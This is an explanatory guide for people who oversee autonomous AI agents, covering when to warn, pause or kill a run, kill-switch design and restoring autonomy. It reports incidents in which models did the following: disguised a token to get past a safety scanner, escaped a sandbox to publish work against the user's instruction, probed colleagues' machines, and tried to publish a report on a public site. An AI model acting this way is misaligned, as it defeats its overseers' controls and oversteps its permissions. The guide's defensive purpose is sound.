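The threshold should depend on how many alarms people will examine. Alarms are easier to review when all those from one run arrive in a single message with the evidence attached, such as the edits the agent keeps undoing. Reviewers should record whether each alarm was correct, so that the team notices when the threshold needs changing.

If an alarm goes off on 5% of healthy runs, an operator with one healthy run a night would be woken by a false alarm about one night in twenty. With ten independent healthy runs a night, false alarms would wake the operator on 40% of nights.

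## Choosing between a warning, supervised operation and killing the run

The right response to an alarm depends on how much harm the problem could do and how disruptive it would be to step in. An alarm that is right half the time may justify waking the operator at night in some cases and not be worth checking in others.

### The cost rule

The operator should intervene when

p × A > C,

where p is the probability that the run is in trouble, A is the loss that the intervention would avoid if it is, and C is the cost of intervening. Suppose a review takes $40 of someone's time and would avert a $1,000 loss. It is worth doing when p is above 40/1,000, or 4%. The six-round success had a 39% chance of involving a shortcut, so a $40 review would pay for itself even if a false success could cost only $103.

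A covers only the part of the loss that stepping in would prevent. The $55 that the overnight operator has already spent doesn't count, because she can't get it back. A review that finds half of all faults prevents half of the loss. C includes the delay to a healthy run and, if she kills it, the value of the work she throws away.

The same rule can choose between interventions, because the operator can work out p × A − C for each and take the highest. Suppose a warning costs $1 and prevents half of the loss, while a review costs $40 and prevents all of it:

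| Loss if nobody steps in | A warning pays above | A review beats a warning above |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 4% | Never |
| $100 | 2% | 78% |
| $1,000 | 0.2% | 7.8% |
| $10,000 | 0.02% | 0.8% |

If the run can only waste another $50 of model use, a warning is better even when she is certain that something is wrong. If it could cost $10,000, she should review it even when the chance that something is wrong is less than one in a hundred. She can also warn the agent first and review the run a few rounds later if nothing has changed, as long as those rounds can't do serious damage.

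### When killing is better than pausing

An operator who pauses a run can still kill it later, but she can't undo a kill. Let V be the value of resuming the run instead of starting a new one. V is negative if a new run would be better. The operator doesn't know V yet, but if an inspection reveals it, she will resume only when V is positive. The advantage of pausing over killing is therefore

E[max(V, 0)] − C − H,

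where E is the average over what she might find, C is the cost of the inspection, and H is the harm that the paused run might still do. The first term can't be negative, so killing needs a specific justification.

One justification for killing the run is that H is large, because a command is still running in the background or someone else could use the agent's credentials. Another is that the operator can't trust the run's state. If the agent may have altered its own logs, an inspection won't reveal V, so the option to resume is worth little. The third is that the work isn't worth resuming, even if the run is harmless.

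The overnight run is in that last position. It has done nothing forbidden, but its current version loses an hour of records when the clocks go back. The files from round 40 predate the faulty lookup table, and by then the program was already 1.35 times as fast as the original. If the job needs 30 more rounds, resuming at the recent rate of $1.55 a round would cost about $47. Based on the cost curve from the earlier runs, starting a new run from the round-40 files would cost about $14, because its history would be short. So the operator kills the old run, checks the round-40 version against last year's outputs, and adds to her instruction that two records can share a local time. She loses the agent's record of what it tried, but much of that record is edits the agent made and then undid.

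### Matching the action to the signal

The cost rule gives each signal a usual first response:

| Signal | Usual first response | When to do something else |
|---|---|---|
| Spending outruns progress | Warning | Pause if a single tool call or a group of helpers could use up the remaining budget |
| Repeated output | Warning, then a pause if the agent keeps repeating | Pause at once if each repeat affects someone outside, such as another email or order |
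| A fresh evaluator rejects the work | Pause and test | Let unrelated work continue if the test is quick |
| Unexpectedly quick success | Hold the result and inspect it | Keep the inspection short if the work passed a thorough, untouched test suite |
| Unauthorised action, or interference with monitoring | Kill | Pause or supervise if the harness blocked the action and the agent then respected the block |

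An agent that wastes work or repeats itself usually loses money slowly, and it may only be missing a piece of information, such as that it has already tried an edit. A warning supplies that information at almost no cost.

A warning is much less useful when a success is disputed or suspiciously quick. The agent would probably defend its work, and the operator needs evidence that the agent doesn't control. The quick run has already finished, so "pausing" it means not using the result until she has inspected it.

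Unauthorised actions are different because every milder response relies on the controls still working. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to its problem, and tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and had its program reassemble them while running, so the scanner did not detect it. The model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

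A warning would have been pointless here, since the block had already shown the agent that the action was off limits. Supervised operation would have been risky, because each step can look harmless to someone approving them one at a time. OpenAI paused internal access to the model after incidents like this one.

A failed attempt doesn't always justify killing the run. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) distinguishes a "control incident" from a "near-miss". In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. A near-miss stops short of that but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Pausing the run after a near-miss preserves the work and gives the operator time to find the gap in the controls.

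In a mild near-miss inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. The operator has little to gain from killing the run if the agent accepts the user's answer, but has much more reason to kill it if the agent disguises the report and tries to publish it again.

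### Supervised operation in practice

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a night, so the operator can't usefully approve each one and has to decide which kinds need approval. Anthropic faced the same problem when it built auto mode, a Claude Code setting that leaves most approvals to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company sorted the actions. The agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can undo bad edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and new helper agents all go to the classifier unless a narrow rule set by the user already allows them. The classifier blocks four main groups of actions:

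- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation
- weakening security, for example by turning off logging
- acting on things the agent has no basis to trust, such as code from an unknown source
- skipping review, or changing things that belong to other people.

This is a good starting list for an operator who uses human approval instead. The classifier also interprets permission narrowly. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete branches on a shared server. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because those could persuade it to make a bad decision.

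In Claude Code's auto mode, no person approves the agent's actions, but the agent returns to supervised operation if too many of them are blocked. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If the agent is running without a user interface, the harness can't ask anyone for approval, so it ends the process.

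The two limits, three blocks in a row and twenty in total, catch different patterns. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a healthy run would have twenty false blocks after about 5,000 calls, so a very long run could reach the limit without doing anything wrong. Three false blocks in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, but they may not be. An agent that retries a wrongly blocked action in slightly different ways could reach three within minutes.

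The person who approves an action should have authority over whatever it affects. If the action would delete rows from a shared database, the database's owner should decide, because the operator mainly wants her job finished. The approver also has to be available. An overnight run that needs approval at one in the morning waits until someone answers, so the operator should allow harmless actions in advance or accept that supervision may mean a long pause.

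People also get used to approving. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To test attention directly, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is direct evidence that alarm fatigue also affects people who review an agent's actions.

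The comparison probably makes the classifier look better than it is. Anthropic was testing its own product while preparing to make it the default, and the testers worked in a practice environment where a bad command couldn't hurt them. The classifier also did worse on a harder test, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly counted it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

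Asking reviewers to make fewer, larger decisions may keep them more alert. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read a plan before they answer. An operator could approve a plan for each stage of the work, then require separate approval only for actions that are destructive or externally visible.

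### Stopping without the agent's cooperation

A stop must not depend on the agent's cooperation, because an agent that has already worked around one control may work around an instruction to stop.

NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* describes a delayed shutdown. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its training environment's internet restrictions. The monitoring system detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left people unsure whether they were meant to stop it. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

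OpenAI has since built a central switch for all of its research work. Every job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from the switch before it generates output for that job. Once someone stops the job, the switch rejects every further request. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that output can continue for up to 35 seconds after the decision, because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking with the switch on every request. OpenAI wants to reduce this delay to zero.

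The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a monitoring model can now order a stop directly. This matters more than a faster switch, which wouldn't have fixed September's delay by itself, since most of the two and a half hours apparently passed before anyone gave the order. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a NIST workshop had warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

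If the switch fails, model output stops. This design can halt healthy jobs, but it prevents an attacker or an agent from getting round the control just by disabling the switch, since that would also stop the model. An operator can build a small version by having the harness request a short-lived permission before each round and stop when it doesn't get one.

Guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA extends the idea of writing criteria before a run to whole organisations. The agencies published it on 16 October 2026 as ten voluntary practices for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies ask these organisations to decide in advance how to respond to defined scenarios, build software that enforces those responses, and rehearse incidents.

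The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that their shutdown policy covers unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that go down or show signs of tampering. A monitor can go down even if the agent did nothing, but nobody can tell whether the run is healthy until it returns. For a harmless job like the overnight one, pausing until then would be enough. Tampering is more serious because the agent may have changed the records an inspection would rely on.

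The practices also treat the agent that caused the incident differently from similar agents. A lawyers' summary in National Law Review describes automatic shutdown for the affected runs and a pause for similar agents while people investigate whether they were involved or had the same weakness. The cost rule supports this split, because the similar agents are less likely to have a problem and their work may be worth resuming.

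A careless shutdown could also destroy evidence that investigators need. The practices call for preserving the model, the environment, network logs, and actions that the controls rejected, as far as the investigation needs them. The logs should have timestamps and resist tampering. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. An operator with a smaller job can save the files, the history and the harness's log before she deletes anything. If the agent could do more damage while she copies them, she should cut off its access first.

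### What a stop leaves behind

When the model stops producing output, whatever it has already started can continue. Four leftovers need separate attention:

| What remains | Why the stop doesn't reach it | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sent messages and published files | Other people already have them | Send a correction and ask recipients to delete their copies |
| Pending payments and orders | A bank or supplier now controls them | Cancel them before they settle, or ask for a refund |
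| Child processes, the programs the agent started | They can keep running after the program that launched them ends | Stop each one, or shut down the machine they run on |
| Live credentials | They work until they expire or someone revokes them | Revoke them at the service that issued them |

During an evaluation, OpenAI's long-horizon model found a faster way to train a small language model. Its user had told it to post results only on Slack, an office messaging service, but the rules of the public contest it was working on called for submissions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then submitted its work on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but couldn't take it back, because other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, including one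 that a rival company's model submitted.

Child processes and credentials are more dangerous because they can still cause new harm. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a warning from the same NIST workshop that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to many connected services. The agent might also have scheduled a job to run later or left a program running on another machine. The operator should stop the model, revoke the credentials, and then look for scheduled jobs and programs that are still running.

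An abrupt stop can also cause damage. If the agent is halfway through moving records between databases, killing it may leave some records in both places and others in neither. When stopping could cause this kind of damage and the agent isn't doing anything worse, it may be safer to let the current operation finish first. For important data, the operator should design such operations so that they either complete or change nothing.

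People affected by an agent's actions may not know that anything has happened. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 cases that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so the agencies' practices aren't mainly written for them.

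The practices tell AI companies to notify affected parties, even those that were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. The article therefore overstates its case if it means that the practices ignore these victims. But the practices offer outsiders little help in protecting themselves. They also tell an AI company to revoke only the credentials it controls, so an outside organisation has to cancel any access it granted.

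Notification can come too late for that. The article reports that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and that Google took about four months to confirm one affecting three companies. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so the evidence may be about to be deleted or already gone when the notice arrives. Mitiga benefits from such worries because it sells security services, but that doesn't change the arithmetic. An operator can avoid some of this delay by listing every outside service the agent can reach, with a contact for each, before the run starts.

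### When choosing afterwards works better than steering

Sometimes the best intervention is to let the run finish and then use the best version it produced. The Clinical Augmented Intelligence group (CLAI) at Massachusetts General Hospital found this with software that repeatedly rewrote its own instructions for detecting symptoms in clinical text.

CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes tests on three symptoms: shortness of breath, chest pain, and the "brain fog" of long COVID. The share of real cases that the software found swung between 100% and zero from one version of the instructions to the next. The swings were worst for brain fog, which only 3% of the patients had. One version was 95% accurate on brain fog but found none of the patients who had it. Labeling every patient as free of brain fog would have been 97% accurate, so that version must also have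 raised false alarms for about 2% of the patients.

The researchers first added a second agent to steer the process. When the software became too cautious, this agent pushed it to report more cases. The software then reported too many, the next correction went too far the other way, and the swings grew. The researchers then tried an agent that chose the best version from the whole run at the end, which avoided the collapses. The chosen versions beat word lists written by experts by 331% on brain fog and by 7% on chest pain, though the larger figure may partly reflect a poor starting point.

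This result is a reason not to intervene every time a score dips, and it fits the earlier finding that too many messages can spoil an agent's work. The experiment is too limited to establish CLAI's broader lesson, that people should let a chaotic process run and then pick the best outcome. It covers one kind of task, and the steering agent may have been bad at steering. A single correction based on a test might have done better than repeated pushes in opposite directions.

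Waiting is safe when bad versions can't affect anything outside the run, the harness saves every version, and the operator has the budget for the remaining rounds. She also needs a reliable way to choose the best version. CLAI's software could have looked excellent on accuracy alone while finding no patients. Even with a good measure, she should test the chosen version again on data that wasn't used to choose it, for the same reason that she retimes the fastest program.

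An agent that can email customers or edit a live database doesn't meet these conditions, because choosing an earlier version won't undo what it did in the meantime. The overnight run meets the first two, since the agent worked on saved copies of the program. But waiting still cost $31 for the twenty rounds after round 40, which produced nothing the operator kept.

### Restoring autonomy

Before restoring an agent's autonomy, the operator should know what went wrong and have made a change that would prevent or catch it next time. National Law Review summarises the agencies' practices for checking this. Engineers rebuild the system from verified versions, fix any weakness the agent exploited, and confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown work. They then replay the incident to see whether the stronger controls would have caught it, and record the decision to restart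 and the remaining risk. Senior leaders must also be satisfied with that risk before the agent starts or resumes.

OpenAI took a similar approach with its long-horizon model. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI then put the model back into a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It restored limited internal access and, several weeks later, reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

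OpenAI gives no catch rate, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. The model also may not have misbehaved the same way the second time, so a replay without incident may show only that the problem didn't recur. Running the new monitor on the recorded actions from the original incident would test it more directly.

Some of the misses labeled "low-severity" are more worrying than the label suggests. In one, the model connected to other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, and did no damage only because the command timed out. Operators reviewing such cases should ask what would have happened if the action had worked.

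Operators can restore an agent's autonomy with fewer permissions than before. The Insider reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, after the September incident, but cut them off from the internet. Without internet access, the gap that the model had used mattered much less, even if other gaps remained.

For a smaller job, the operator can restore autonomy one type of action at a time. If an agent deleted the wrong files, she might let it edit freely but require approval for every deletion until it has made a set number of acceptable requests. The earlier calculation for healthy runs also applies here. If 59 requests in a row are acceptable, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such requests are bad, provided that they are independent and later requests resemble them. That guarantee is too weak for deleting customer records, so she should probably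 always require approval for those deletions. An agent may also behave differently when it detects that someone is checking.

She doesn't need this gradual approach when the agent's conduct wasn't at fault. The overnight agent never exceeded its permissions, so she can give the new run full autonomy inside the project folder once the tests include the day the clocks went back and the harness pauses the run when the same files keep returning to an earlier state.
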